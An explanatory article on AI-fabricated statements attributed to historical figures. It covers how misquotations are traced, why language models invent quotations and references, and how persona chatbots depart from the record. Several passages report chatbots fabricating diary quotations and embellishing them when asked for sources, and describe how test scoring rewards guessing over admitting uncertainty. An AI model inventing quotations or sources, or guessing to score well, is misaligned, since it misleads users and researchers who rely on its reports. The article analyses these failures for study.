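# AI-Fabricated Statements by Historical Figures in Education and Media

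## What counts as a fabricated statement, and how is one detected?

AI-fabricated statements by historical figures are words, opinions or feelings that AI software attributes to real people from the past without support in the surviving record. They appear in ordinary chatbot answers, educational products that let users "talk" to a famous person, and animated videos. People misquoted the dead long before this software existed, and the methods that historians, librarians and fact-checkers developed to catch those misquotations also apply to the new ones.

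Most of these products run on a language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write new text. The user's question or instruction is the prompt. The developer usually gives the model standing instructions beforehand, called the system prompt, which set its role and tone. A persona chatbot is a chatbot whose system prompt or training makes it answer in the first person as a particular individual. When a model presents something false as fact, people often call the result a hallucination. According to the San Diego State University Library guide *What is an AI hallucination?*, such output does not mean that the tool is working incorrectly, since it is designed to create new content from patterns.

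A quotation invented long before AI shows how such statements can be checked. On Flag Day, 14 June 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security posted a description of the American flag on X and attributed it to George Washington: "We take the stars from heaven, the red from our mother ...". Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, found no match in Founders Online, the National Archives' database of writings by seven Founding Fathers. Two days after the post, O'Toole (2026) reported in *Quote Trace* that the earliest version he could find was in an almanac for 1903. It appeared in an article by Augustus Bedford, who described Washington speaking the words while gazing at the flag. Bedford gave no source, and Washington had died in 1799. O'Toole thinks the line may have started in a play or story, but the one Flag Day drama he found that contains it dates from 1908, too late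 to be the origin. The content is also suspicious because, as the commentator Andy Craig pointed out in remarks relayed by The New Republic, some of the features the line explains were not yet standard when the country adopted the flag. That makes the line an anachronism, meaning that it contains knowledge, wording or attitudes that the person or period could not have had.

### Kinds of error

On present evidence, the flag line is a fabricated quotation, meaning words presented as someone's own for which no source exists. Chatbots can write these on request. In *AI Churchill Quotes*, the Churchill historian Richard Langworth describes ChatGPT offering lines about bananas in Churchill's style, including "Bananas are the fruit of victory." ChatGPT labelled them fictional, which keeps an invented line from passing as a quotation as long as the label stays with it. Churchill did talk about bananas,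 as Langworth showed from scans of 20 million published words, and Langworth put the genuine remarks online. *Churchillian Shakespeare* reports that on a later try the chatbot had not picked them up and offered "something he never said".

An altered quotation changes words that the person really said. In 1838, Lincoln told an audience in Springfield, Illinois, that the nation "must live through all time, or die by suicide." Christian McWhirter, then the Lincoln historian at the Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum, writes in *Did Lincoln say that?* (2021) that in his experience this is Lincoln's most misquoted passage. It often circulates as a flat statement that America can fall only from within, which keeps the gist. A popular version of a Theodore Roosevelt statement changes the meaning. It gives immigrants five years to learn English or leave, but the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential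 Library's *Did TR Really Say That?* points to a 1915 speech in which he set no such time limit and stressed that immigrants must have the opportunity to learn.

Misattribution credits real words to the wrong person. A maxim about leaders who inspire others to "dream more, learn more, do more and become more" appears on T-shirts under John Quincy Adams's name. Its most likely author is the singer Dolly Parton, who contributed a version to a book in 1997, according to *Quote Origin* (quoteresearch, 2011). (O'Toole signs the articles on his website, Quote Investigator, as quoteresearch.) Sometimes the famous person gave credit and later readers dropped it. Roosevelt credited "Do what you can, with what you've got, where you are" to Squire Bill Widener of Virginia in his autobiography, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Common Misquotes*.

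Genuine words can also mislead in a false context. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1991, the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in an article by the journalist Janet Malcolm. The article quoted Masson as saying that a colleague had urged him to keep silent because it was "the honorable thing to do", and that the man "had the wrong man". On the interview tape, several sentences separated the two remarks, including a hint that quiet acceptance might get Masson his post back. Masson argued that his retort responded to something quite different from the appeal to honour.

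An invented position is an opinion, feeling or motive attributed to a person without support in the record, with or without quotation marks. One widely shared passage has Washington advising a free people to keep enough arms to hold off anyone who might abuse them, "which would include their own government." O'Toole (2026), in *Fake GW quote*, credits several researchers with identifying the real 1790 statement behind it. The clause about the government was invented, and it is why people share the passage.

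In the opposite case, the words are false but the idea is more or less right. O'Toole calls one way this happens "ventriloquy". An observer studies a prominent person's work and, in the definition that TeleRead (2017) reprints from his book, "develops a novel statement encapsulating an idea expressed by that person", which others then mistake for a quotation. A popular aphorism about constant lying, credited to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, seems similar. Berkowitz (2024), in *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations*, treats it as an altered quotation and presents the real passages it probably came from.

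A portrayal can be unfair even after a false quotation is corrected. Theodore Roosevelt did not coin the saying that the only good Indian is a dead Indian. But the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library adds that in an 1886 lecture he said he would not go quite that far, though he believed it of nine out of ten. A correction that removed the false line without mentioning the lecture would leave readers with too kind a picture of him.

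### Why first-person replies are a special case

In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that readers ordinarily take quotation marks to mean that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim. No reasonable reader would make that assumption about an obviously hypothetical conversation. A notice that a work is docudrama or historical fiction, or that the author reconstructed conversations from memory, may also be enough to warn readers that the quotations aren't verbatim. For the purposes of libel, the Court treated a deliberate alteration of a quotation as a falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning.

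These rules work badly for persona chatbots. The whole reply is in the figure's voice, with no quotation marks or narrator to distinguish phrases taken from a letter from phrases the model made up. Nearly every sentence is new. Calling the whole reply a fabricated quotation would not be useful, just as it would not be useful for the invented lines an actor speaks as a king in a history play.

The comparison with fiction has limits, though. The Court thought that readers could take Malcolm's quotations at face value because her article purported to be nonfiction and the magazine was known for accuracy. A chatbot in a history lesson or a museum comes with similar signals. It seems more sensible to judge the parts of its reply separately. If the reply includes words presented as coming from a particular letter, that is a quotation, and a researcher can check it like any other. The rest can be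 judged by whether the record supports the position, and whether the person could have held it, or put it that way, at the time. With an AI-animated video, such as one of John Adams, it also matters who wrote the script, since a person may have written every word and used AI only for the face and voice.

### How a researcher checks a quotation

The fact-checking site Snopes describes authentication as "basically a process of elimination". A second government misquotation, from the same week as the Washington post, shows the steps. The Office of Personnel Management hung a giant banner on the front of its building, which is named after Theodore Roosevelt. The banner showed his portrait and the words "Courage is not having the strength to go on", then said that courage is going on when you lack the strength.

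The first step is to search digitised newspapers and books for the earliest appearance of the words, in any form and under any name. For the courage line, quoteresearch (2026), in *Quote Origin*, found a poem by Ken Harris in an Ohio newspaper of February 1972, 53 years after Roosevelt's death. Harris wrote "haven't got the strength", so a search for the banner's exact wording would have missed the poem. Columnists reprinted it under Harris's name in 1979 and 1986, and a 1990 collection of sayings printed the sentence without a name. In 1997 an anthology by George and Karen Grant presented it as Roosevelt's advice to his daughter Alice, and by 2012 another book had attributed it to Napoleon.

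The next step is to check the source that the attribution cites, if it cites one. The Grants' note looked thorough, with a volume number, publisher, year and page. O'Toole checked the volume and did not find the quotation on page 331, which was not among the letters, or anywhere else in the book. Prucher (2026), in *Quote Trace*, searched the 1919 edition of Roosevelt's letters to his children, from which the later volume drew, and did not find it there either. Even a full citation is weak evidence until someone has checked it. A genuine quotation can also have a false citation. *Misquoting Honest Abe*, an essay by McWhirter in The Civil War Monitor, mentions a genuine Lincoln sentence that the book site Goodreads credits to a nonexistent twelfth volume of his *Collected Works*.

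Researchers can usually check a quotation attributed to a well-documented person against a scholarly edition of that person's papers. Lincoln's *Collected Works* can be searched online for free, and the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Quotes* page lists sayings attributed to Roosevelt and gives a source for those its researchers could verify. Some developers now try to automate this kind of lookup. Recordings are better evidence than notes, but they can be incomplete. Janet Malcolm, for example, maintained that some of her talks with Jeffrey Masson took place on walks, in cars or while her recorder was broken.

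Translated quotations are harder to check because a search in English cannot find a primary source, a document from the person or period itself, in another language. The "Chinese curse" about living in interesting times has no known Chinese original. The earliest strong match quoteresearch (2015) reports in *Quote Origin* is a 1936 speech by the British statesman Austen Chamberlain, who had heard it from a diplomat. The French original of "Let them eat cake" shows that the attribution to Marie Antoinette is wrong. As The Dish's *Let Them Eat Brioche* (2012) explains, the line comes from Rousseau's *Confessions*, which he wrote before she came to Versailles. He attributes it to an unnamed "great princess", and the food is brioche.

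Last, the researcher asks experts on the figure's papers. The New Republic reported that a historian who codirects the Theodore Roosevelt Center told the *Washington Post* "for certain" that the courage line did not originate with Roosevelt. A spokesperson for the personnel office dismissed the error. O'Toole was more cautious, calling the attribution unlikely and saying he could not support it. A failed search alone can't support a stronger conclusion.

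A failed search for an early source is evidence, sometimes strong, that a quotation is fabricated. Snopes' *Did Washington Say When Nation Mistrusts Citizens with Guns* found no trace of one supposed Washington saying in Google Books until after 2011, and it is hard to see how a genuine one could have gone unnoticed for two centuries. But an earlier source may still turn up. Lighter (2025), in *Fake GW quote*, could trace the passage about arms and government back only to 2008, and a later message in the same discussion traced it to a militia newsletter of October 1996. Washington had been dead for nearly 200 years by then, so the verdict holds, but such a find could overturn the verdict on a quotation that first appeared closer to the speaker's lifetime.

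Much of what people say is also never written down, or is written down only much later. Don and Virginia Fehrenbacher's *Recollected Words of Abraham Lincoln* (1996) grades remarks that other people remembered him making. Lincoln's statement that he never felt more certain of doing right than in signing the Emancipation Proclamation gets a C because the witness wrote it down 28 years later. "You can fool all the people some of the time" gets a D, according to History News Network's *You Can Fool All the People*, because the claims that he said it came nearly half a century later. Neither is a proven fabrication, so "unverified" is the more accurate label for both. How much a missing source counts against a quotation depends on how much of the person's speech and writing survives.

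### Misquotation before AI

No evidence shows that AI produced either of the government's June 2026 misquotations. One line was in print by 1902, and the other was attributed to Roosevelt by 1997.

The best available estimate of how common such errors were comes from McWhirter in The Civil War Monitor. In 15 years at the Lincoln library, he received what "must have" been hundreds of requests to authenticate Lincoln quotations, and his "rough guess" is that about 75% of the quotations were fake or at least impossible to verify. He kept no tally, and people are more likely to ask about a quotation they already doubt, so the figure doesn't measure the share of bad quotations among all those attributed to Lincoln. It does suggest that a model trained on the open internet has absorbed many such quotations.

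The problem also predates the internet. Lincoln Lore's *Spurious, Hearsay and Obscure Lincoln Quotations* (1949) described an almost unlimited supply of hearsay. Some inventions were deliberate. House Divided's *We Got Punked, Lincoln Forgery Style* (2012) recounts how forgers sold Lincoln documents to collectors, and how somebody in the Populist era of the late nineteenth century made up a Lincoln warning about corporations that the journalist Jonathan Alter and the historian Paul Kennedy, among others, later repeated. Scholars have also repeated false quotations in their own fields. *Words FDR Never Said* collects examples, starting in 1966, of writers on New Deal art who attributed the same remark about painting Lenin's head on the Justice Building to Franklin Roosevelt, often with no citation.

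Most errors seem to have been accidents, although O'Toole concedes that deliberate forgery is hard to prove. Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain*, a reprinted New York Times article, lists ten mechanisms from his book and describes one case. A 1971 textbook quoted a line from a Hollywood film, "Any idiot can face a crisis", and praised the supposed screenwriter as an heir of Anton Chekhov. Ten years later, people were attributing the line to Chekhov. Either a careless reader saw his name nearby and credited him, or the line sounded so much like him that people assumed it was his.

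Language models are now trained on this material and repeat it. McWhirter tested Google's AI on two sayings often credited to Lincoln. It correctly labeled "Whatever you are, be a good one" a fake. McWhirter traces the other, "The best way to predict the future is to create it", to the physicist Dennis Gabor. The AI's answer cited "no concrete evidence" that Lincoln had said it, but did not mention Gabor.

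## Why does a chatbot invent quotations?

A language model that answers from its training alone generates a quotation, including any quotation marks and page numbers, one token at a time rather than looking it up. Tokens are words or pieces of words, as well as punctuation and numbers. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The procedure is the same whether the model reproduces a sentence from that text or produces a new one.

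In an early example, *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Little describes asking ChatGPT for quotations from his own book *Confronting Evil in History* that would explain its "historicized theory of human nature". ChatGPT supplied five, each with a page number. None is in the book, and one was supposedly on page 97, although the book has only 68 pages. The book came out in October 2022, after the model's training text ended in 2021. Two of the five invented quotations used the phrase from Little's question.

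### Why famous passages come out intact

The probability that a model will reproduce a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each. The chance of getting them all right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. For an even chance, the tokens' probabilities have to average about 98.6%. A model almost never assigns probabilities that high throughout a passage unless it has memorised the passage.

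Cooper and colleagues used this calculation to test 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. These tests show what a model has stored, but they used models that only continue a text, and a chatbot built on the same model may behave differently.

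Repetition is a large part of the explanation. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) names heavy duplication in the training data as a common cause of word-for-word memorisation. With ordinary training text, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was frequent or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by experiment. They put book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data of several models, and randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so a text that appeared once was memorised more strongly in a small collection than in a large one. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

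A model's ability to quote historical figures accurately probably differs sharply between widely copied texts and rare ones. The Gettysburg Address is on many web pages, so a model can recite it. A letter printed only in a scholarly edition may be in the training text once or not at all, but the model may still have learned the writer's vocabulary, subjects and rhythm from better-known works. It can then string together plausible words into a sentence that the person never wrote.

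### Why misquotations come out intact too

A chatbot can reproduce a false quotation as easily as a real one if enough websites repeat it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes "garbage in, garbage out" among its causes of error and cites several studies in which models replicated mistakes from their training data. The paper does not discuss quotations, but the line about courage that anthologies credit to Theodore Roosevelt is this kind of mistake.

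*Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper, describes a theory of hallucination in which a fact is any statement that can occur in the source documents, and a hallucination is a statement that cannot. Under this theory, a chatbot that falsely credits Lincoln with a saying because thousands of web pages do so is reporting a "fact". A historian would still call it a misattribution or a fabricated quotation. The difference matters because training a model to hold back when it is uncertain would do little about a misquotation to which it assigns a high probability.

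Training after pretraining reduces some common misconceptions, according to Kalai and colleagues. The web also has corrections for at least the best-known misquotations. Either may help explain why Google's AI correctly told McWhirter that "Whatever you are, be a good one" is not Lincoln's.

### A diary that is not online

In 2026 Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, asked three chatbots about a text that was probably in none of their training data. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes the text, the diary of a 16-year-old Japanese schoolgirl, Setsuko S., whose surname the article withholds. During the Second World War she was evacuated to the Japanese countryside, where she went to school and worked in an aircraft factory. On 20 August 1944, more than a month after US forces had taken the Pacific island of Saipan, she wrote about a newspaper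 report on the civilians who had killed themselves there. She ended by hoping that she would be no weaker than the Japanese women who had died. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019. Sand translated one paragraph for students, and it is not online.

A puzzling misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a chatbot had somehow acquired the translation. At the end of the spring semester, Sand asked Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. had written about Saipan in her diary.

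ChatGPT answered with several lines of direct quotation, all fabricated. It also described this almost unknown diary as "one of the most frequently cited". When Sand asked ChatGPT and Gemini further questions and requested sources, both added to their stories.

Gemini's answer contained several kinds of error. It said that Setsuko was a typist at a company on Saipan, where she had never been. It also misattributed a quotation, saying that her diary opened with the words "Now begins our cave life", which a quick search traced to the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier. Popular accounts of the battle often quote that phrase online, so the error is understandable for a model trained on text where the phrase often appears near the words "diary" and "Saipan". Finally, Gemini invented a shift in her outlook from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment", which is close to the opposite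 of what she wrote in the entry that Sand teaches.

Sand had not mentioned the battle or said that Setsuko was on the island. But most English writing that connects Saipan with Japan is about the battle, and Sand thinks this is why the chatbots put her in it. Sand calls this a "lowest common denominator problem", in which the most popular sources outweigh the rare ones. One would also expect this from next-word prediction, because when the model has no diary to draw on, the likeliest continuation is a typical diary from the Battle of Saipan.

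DeepSeek answered correctly that there were no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary. A chatbot can evidently give a good answer about a text it does not have, but this doesn't make DeepSeek reliable in general. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked an earlier DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

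This was one informal test, with one main question and three chatbots. Sand does not report repeating it, and the same chatbot can behave differently on another day. In January 2023, ChatGPT gave Little a detailed description of his book. It later replied that it had no information about the book, and in March it gave him the false quotations. Sand hesitates to draw a general conclusion from the test, but suggests that invention is fundamental to the design of these systems. Sand also suggests that companies put plausibility before truth to keep users hooked, though three answers cannot establish what a company intended. DeepSeek's reply is also some evidence that a chatbot asked about an unknown text does not have to invent one.

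### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offer a statistical explanation of why models invent things. They published a revised version in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even if the training text contains no errors.

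The proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. The judging task is to sort a list of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A language model can do this by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least roughly twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. A model learns to tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot tell true birthdays from false ones for people whose birthdays it has never seen, so it will also write false ones.

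The number of false statements a model makes depends on how much its training text leaves out, which can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text will be ones the model has not seen. After pretraining, the model mentions birthdays about as often as real text does, so it has to give some date even when it has not seen the right one. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. It rarely makes mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the training text.

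The result applies to arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, and to a model that has had only pretraining. A quotation is less arbitrary than a birthday, because the speaker's style and subject narrow down the wording. But they seldom determine it, and a sentence has far more plausible wrong versions than a birthday does. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the same problem with a remark that appears in a single edition of someone's letters. Setsuko's diary probably did not appear in the training data at all, so a model with only pretraining could have drawn only on other wartime diaries.

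### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined for the 2025 paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only a little.

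When a test gives points only for correct answers, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and one that says "I don't know" has no chance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports scores from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. An older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. A newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

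A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × L.

With no penalty, the expected score for a guess is p, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. If the penalty is L = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the examiner wants, a guess is worth more than zero only if p × (1 − t) is greater than t × (1 − p), which simplifies to p greater than t. The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure who said something.

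| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for an error | Average value of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

With a penalty of 1, the two OpenAI models would change places. For every 100 questions, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can adjust. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions when the stated penalty was higher, but still too few. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

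The arithmetic shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but nobody has measured how much of any chatbot's invention comes from that reward. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that they influence which models developers build and release. The company also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

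### When the model recognises a name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for the internal mechanism that makes the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, decline to answer. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed.

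One of the researchers' questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone with that name. When they had it continue a sentence about him, as a model does after pretraining, its completion was "pickleball". When they asked it as a chatbot, its reply was an apology that it could not find a record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Familiar names and topics switch these features off, as the name Michael Jordan did, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

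The weakness is that the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too.

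The same thing could easily happen with historical figures. A model will recognise Lincoln's name whether or not he ever spoke about the subject in the user's question. If the name alone switches off the default refusal, the model will produce something that sounds like Lincoln. Models might then invent quotations for the most famous people, even though they have memorised those people's real quotations best. Nobody seems to have traced this with a request for a historical quotation, so it remains an inference from the Karpathy case.

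Setsuko's name was not famous, yet two chatbots invented a diary for her. The familiar subject of Saipan may have had the same effect as a familiar name, or Gemini and ChatGPT may work differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sand's test can't show which explanation, if either, is right. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their account is incomplete. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to change the features a great deal to get interesting effects. In one experiment, activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan.

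### Invented academic references

Invented academic references are the best-measured parallel to invented quotations. References are easier to check on a large scale because they have a standard form and researchers can look them up in publication databases. No comparable database covers everything historical figures said.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked the 69,557 results against three databases. The share that appeared to be invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates are probably a little lower, because eight of 75 references classed as invented proved real when checked. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini invented far fewer references than GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. Many of the ten were small, cheap models, so the figures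 do not describe the best systems of 2026.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range in computer science, from 14.23% to 94.93% across 13 models and 375,440 references. They explain an invented reference as a combination of likely parts, such as a real author in the field, a plausible title and a prestigious journal or conference. A chatbot may invent a quotation in much the same way, by combining a famous name, a typical subject and a familiar style.

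Familiarity also matters. All ten of Naser's models invented more references when asked for recent works than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, which other publications mention more often. Naser also cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% of those on less familiar mental disorders. But lack of repetition can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues point out that most publications are listed in many places, including CVs, websites and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in a model's training data. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. If so, a chatbot may also get a quotation wrong even when it appears in several books.

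Asking for a reference also affects whether a chatbot invents one. When Naser asked questions on the same topics without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Asking for "a quotation from Churchill about railways" may create a similar risk, because a reply without a quotation would not fulfil the request. A persona chatbot carries this risk even when no one asks for a quotation, since everything it writes is in the figure's voice.

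These percentages can't be applied to quotations, which researchers have tested separately. A reference usually either exists or does not, while a quotation can be nearly right, or genuine but credited to the wrong person.

Invented references have also begun to appear in published papers. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 and confirmed 739 as invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. People must have made some of these errors, because the period begins before ChatGPT existed. Xu and colleagues warn that future models trained on such papers may repeat the false references. Misquotations already spread this way from one anthology to the next.

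Naser found that agreement between models was a fairly effective filter. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. The method would probably be less reliable for quotations, because models trained on the same websites can all repeat the same misquotation.

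## Why do chatbots playing historical figures depart from the record?

A chatbot that plays Theodore Roosevelt can invent quotations for the same reasons as any other chatbot. The role adds problems because the model must answer as one person at one point in history, but it learned from text by millions of people, most of it recent.

### How developers build a persona

The simplest way to create a persona chatbot is to write a system prompt. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt for characters from novels that named the character, asked for that character's "tone, manner, and vocabulary", set a date within the story and prohibited any mention of later events. Developers can also add sample answers to the prompt, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Those examples may not come from the historical person. In *When Role-playing,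 Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned each of their personas, including Darwin, on 300 questions that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had answered.

An invented system prompt for a classroom Roosevelt shows where distortions can enter:

| Instruction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| You are Theodore Roosevelt. It is December 1915. | The name calls up everything the model absorbed about Roosevelt, including sayings that are not his. |
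| Answer every question in the first person, in Roosevelt's tone and vocabulary. | "Every question" includes those on which he left no known opinion, so the model has to infer one. |
| You know nothing that happened after this date. | The later knowledge is still in the model and can affect the answer. |
| You are talking to twelve-year-olds. Be warm, encouraging and respectful of everyone. | Roosevelt was not respectful of everyone. Warmth may also make the chatbot too ready to agree. |
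| Never break character. | The chatbot can't step out of the role to explain that the record is silent. |

These instructions can conflict, even though none of them requires a false statement. If a pupil asks what Roosevelt thinks of Native Americans, the model cannot be both faithful to his 1886 lecture and respectful of everyone. The prompt does not specify which matters more, so the model's answer depends on how the developer trained it.

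### Gaps filled by inference

Even well-documented people left no recorded opinion on most of the things a user might ask about. A historian can reply that nobody knows, but a persona chatbot told to stay in character is more likely to infer an answer from the figure's other views, or from what similar people of the period tended to think. The invented position may be a reasonable guess, but the chatbot does not identify it as one.

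Accurate details can make such guesses more convincing. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models play people of the late Iron Age, each with a supplied set of memories. One model mentioned the Atuatuci, a real tribe that Julius Caesar wrote about, although the tribe did not appear in those memories. The paper still classes such additions as "plausible narrative expansion" and warns that a real name does not make a generated statement evidence.

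Sometimes the record exists, but the model has not learned it well enough. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models imitate writers of the past, gives an example from women's fashion. A genuine sentence from an American ladies' magazine of 1871 describes a dress of blue piqué with a "guimpe of white nainsook" and Valenciennes lace. A language model's imitation describes a sleeve that widens toward the elbow and ends in a frill of lace, "which gives a light and graceful effect". Another model, Claude Opus 5, correctly identified the imitation. Its explanation was that the sentence names no fabric and seems to average the sleeves of two different decades. Similarly, two chatbots replaced Setsuko's diary, an unusual document, with a typical one.

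### Knowledge from after the person's time

A date in the prompt does not remove what the model learned about later events. TimeChara, the test for which Ahn and colleagues wrote their prompt, was an early attempt to measure how often such knowledge appears in a character's answers. It has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. In one example, the model plays Harry in his first year at school, and the interviewer asks who his wife is. With the plain prompt, which included an instruction not to mention later events, GPT-4o handled only 46% of the questions about the future correctly. It scored 90% on questions about events the character had witnessed.

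Most of these failures are not explained by ignorance of the plot. When Ahn and colleagues added a step in which the model first worked out whether a question concerned the future, the score rose from 46% to 94.5%. However, GPT-4 Turbo, which graded the answers, tended to give slightly lower marks for personality to characters who admitted that they did not know something. Aiming for the most vivid character may therefore make a chatbot less accurate.

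All 14 characters are fictional, so answers are easier to judge than they could be for real people. A novel contains everything there is to know about its characters, which rarely leaves the right answer in doubt. *ArcANE* (2026), a later test, checks whether a character's behaviour fits a given point in the story, but it too uses characters from narratives.

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked who was president of the United States at various times, including after the figure's death. On questions about the time after the figure's death, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer or said it did not know 18.7% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano, did so less than 3% of the time. Llama often said it did not know and then answered anyway. When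 asked for the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie, whose husband Pierre died in 1906, first replied that it did not know, then added: "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

The prompt in this experiment included no instruction to ignore later events, and Bai and colleagues accept that some users may want a figure who can comment on the present. But role-play also made the models less accurate. They answered all the questions about presidents correctly without a role, but about 8% of the answers from Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano were wrong when they played one. Accuracy also fell when the models played living people, so confusion about death was not the only cause.

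In *CHARM*, a newer test, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) used 40 characters from five cultural regions. Half were fictional and half were real, including Queen Victoria, Confucius and King Sejong of Korea. The researchers asked about each modern concept directly and indirectly, in separate conversations. For example, they might ask whether Shakespeare knows what a smartphone is, and separately ask what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies. The indirect question had five possible answers, including "I cannot answer that question". In 65% of cases, GPT-4o denied knowing the modern concept but still answered the indirect question about it. GPT-5.5, a much newer model, did so in 4.5% of cases.

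GPT-5.5 still failed the same way in 87.8% of cases when the question was about a person or character from outside the figure's world. For example, a model playing Shakespeare would deny knowing Beth Harmon, the chess player in *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly name the man who taught her the game. Han and colleagues suggest that specific facts about people are harder for models to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter, because the question about the battery is addressed to Shakespeare, while "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like an ordinary quiz question, and a model may answer it as one. The averages combine real figures with fictional ones such as Sherlock Holmes, so they don't give an error rate for historical people.

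Hindsight in a chatbot's answer is harder to detect than an obvious anachronism, such as a mention of a smartphone. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers told three models that their knowledge ended on a certain date. When a question asked directly about something later, the models adjusted their answer about 82.5% of the time. When a later event affected the answer but the question didn't ask about it, they did so only 19.2% of the time. For instance, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff. Models that reason at length before answering did better, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of these questions.

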